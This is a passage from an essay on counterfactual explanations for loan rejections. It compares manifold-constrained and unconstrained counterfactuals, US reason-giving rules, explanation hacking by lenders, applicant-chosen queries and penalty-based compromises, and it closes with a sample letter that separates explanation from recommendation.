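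The commentary allows various methods for choosing the reasons and describes two. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group. One uses applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses all applicants. Under rule C, the comparison looks like this:

| | Points for income | Points for savings |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant, at (40, 8) | −120 | 160 |
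| Applicants at the pass mark, at (50, 10) | −150 | 200 |
| Average of all applicants, at (60, 12) | −180 | 240 |

By either method, the applicant did better than the comparison group on income and worse on savings, so savings are the reason for the rejection. The gaps from the average applicant, +60 for income and −80 for savings, are also the interventional Shapley values.

A lender who turned the constrained counterfactual into a list of reasons would give some wrong ones. The list would include income, which helped the applicant, and under rule A it would also include savings, which the lender doesn't score. The American rule therefore favours explanations that are true to the model when a lender states its reasons. It doesn't require a counterfactual, and this part of the commentary doesn't forbid a lender from adding (50, 10) as advice.

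Both legal systems suggest that a lender should give an accurate account of its decision, whatever else it offers, but neither settles whether counterfactual explanations should be constrained to the data manifold.

### Who decides what the explanation is for?

The purpose-based view works best when everyone knows the purpose. But a rejected applicant may get only one letter and use it to understand the decision, look for mistakes and plan what to do next. They may not know which of these they need until they have read it.

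Applicants are also likely to treat any explanation they receive as advice. Amgoud and Cooper cite work by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. Someone who reads that they would have got the loan on £36,600 might reasonably wonder whether they should work fewer hours. So an explanation meant only to help people understand a decision can still do harm when they take it as advice.

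A more serious problem is that the institution chooses the purpose. A model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so the institution can search until it finds one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. They consider recourse especially vulnerable because judgements about what is feasible leave so much room for choice.

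Recourse also shifts responsibility to the applicant. They give the example of a fire that spreads quickly because a landlord used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed fountains instead. This is true, and the tenants could act on it in their next home, but it diverts attention from the landlord's offence. A lender using rule C could do the same by recommending (50, 10), which is correct and sounds sensible but doesn't reveal that the lender penalises income.

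The manifold constraint makes it easier for a lender to leave out embarrassing counterfactuals, because it provides a respectable technical reason for doing so. But removing the constraint wouldn't solve the problem, because the lender would then have even more counterfactuals to choose from.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that institutions state their assumptions and methods in advance and keep to them, even when the resulting explanation suits nobody. This would stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still adopt a convenient method for everyone, so somebody outside the institution would also need to examine the method.

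Huang and Grote think that even an honest account of the main reason for a decision is not enough for someone contesting it. If changing only a person's race would have changed the outcome, that person has grounds for complaint even if another factor mattered more. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

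In the lending example, an applicant who knows that the lender uses one of the three rules can identify which one by asking about at most two changed versions of their own file. They ask first about (50, 8), which only rule A approves. If the answer is no, they ask about (40, 8.5), which rule C approves and rule B rejects. If the lender answers only questions about cases on the manifold, no number of questions will identify the rule, because the rules agree on every such case.

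Real applicants wouldn't start with a list of three candidate rules, and the case worker's help would cost money. Answering applicants' questions also lets people copy the model or infer private information from it, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of questions. Even so, letting applicants choose some of the counterfactuals most directly addresses the worry that the institution will choose them all.

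### Penalties, warnings and labels

Some researchers try to account for both considerations in one search. Altmeyer and colleagues do this with a method that puts faithfulness to the classifier first. A simpler compromise is to replace the hard constraint with a penalty for leaving the manifold.

For the applicant under rule C, suppose a change in savings counts five times as much as the same change in income, and the search adds a penalty of w × |5 × savings − income|, which is zero on the line. The total for (40, 8.5) is then 2.5 for distance plus 2.5w for leaving the line. The total for (50, 10) is 20, all for distance. The totals are equal when w is 7. The search returns (40, 8.5) when w is lower and (50, 10) when it is higher, so the applicant still gets one of the two original answers, depending on a weight they never see.

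Squaring the distances and the penalty does produce a blend. With w at 25, the answer is (44.4, 9.16), which is worse in some ways than either alternative. To follow it, the applicant would have to earn £4,400 more, although extra income can only lower the score under rule C. The applicant also cannot tell that the increase comes from the penalty rather than the rule.

A better use of soft constraints is to show people the trade-off. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe work by Dandl and colleagues that explores trade-offs between the number of changes, closeness to observed cases and plausibility without fixing the weights in advance, which gives the user more options. The applicant could then see both (40, 8.5) and (50, 10), but would still need to know what each was for.

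The lender could also leave the search unconstrained and attach a warning to any counterfactual far from the data. This keeps information that a filter would remove, but the lender would still face the difficulty of deciding what counts as far. If it warns about points more than 1 away from the line in savings, (40, 8.5) gets no warning, though its approval is an accident of training. Under rule A, the counterfactual (50, 8) gets a warning even though it reflects a sensible rule. The applicant would also need to know whether the warning means that few people are in this position or that the lender may not honour the counterfactual, because the two call for different responses.

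A warning may be more useful when it concerns the applicant's own case. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient, Yaojun. A hospital's model places him at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with thalassaemia tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. His best argument is that he differs from the patients the model learned from. Huang and Grote note that a model's uncertainty about a person isn't really an explanation, but can still help that person challenge the result.

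The simplest compromise is to give two answers and label them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend this when the explanation and the useful advice differ, with the word "recommendation" for the advice. For the applicant under rule C, the letter might read:

> We have declined your loan application, mainly because of your savings. Our records show that you earn £40,000 a year and save £8,000 a year. If you tell us that either figure is wrong, we will score your application again. You scored 40, and we approve applications that score 50 or more. Our rule adds points for savings and subtracts points for income. We would have approved you if you had saved £8,500 with the same income, or earned £36,600 with the same savings. These figures explain our decision, and we are not advising you to earn less. Nearly everyone who has applied to us saved about a fifth of their income, so we have no evidence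 on how well our rule works for people who save much more or less than that. We recommend saving more before you reapply. Another £500 a year would be enough under our current rule. An income of £50,000 with savings of £10,000 would also be enough, and is more likely to remain so if we change the rule. A higher income without higher savings would reduce your score. If you reapply within the next 12 months, we will assess you under the current rule. If you disagree with this decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it. You can also send us up to five changed versions of your details, and we will tell you which ones we would have approved.

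Huang and Grote also suggest showing the applicant their recorded data. They point out that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find a mistake in a file, because the one that would reveal it may never be generated. Checking the file with the applicant is easier and more reliable.

The letter is short because the lender's rule has only two features. If the rule had a hundred, the lender would again have to choose which counterfactuals to print under each heading, and the labels wouldn't stop it from cherry-picking. The 12-month promise could also be expensive if many people saved another £500 and then defaulted.

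A lender would probably not send this letter, because the sentence about subtracting points for income would prompt immediate complaints. If the letter only recommended reaching (50, 10), the lender would avoid those complaints and could keep using rule C.
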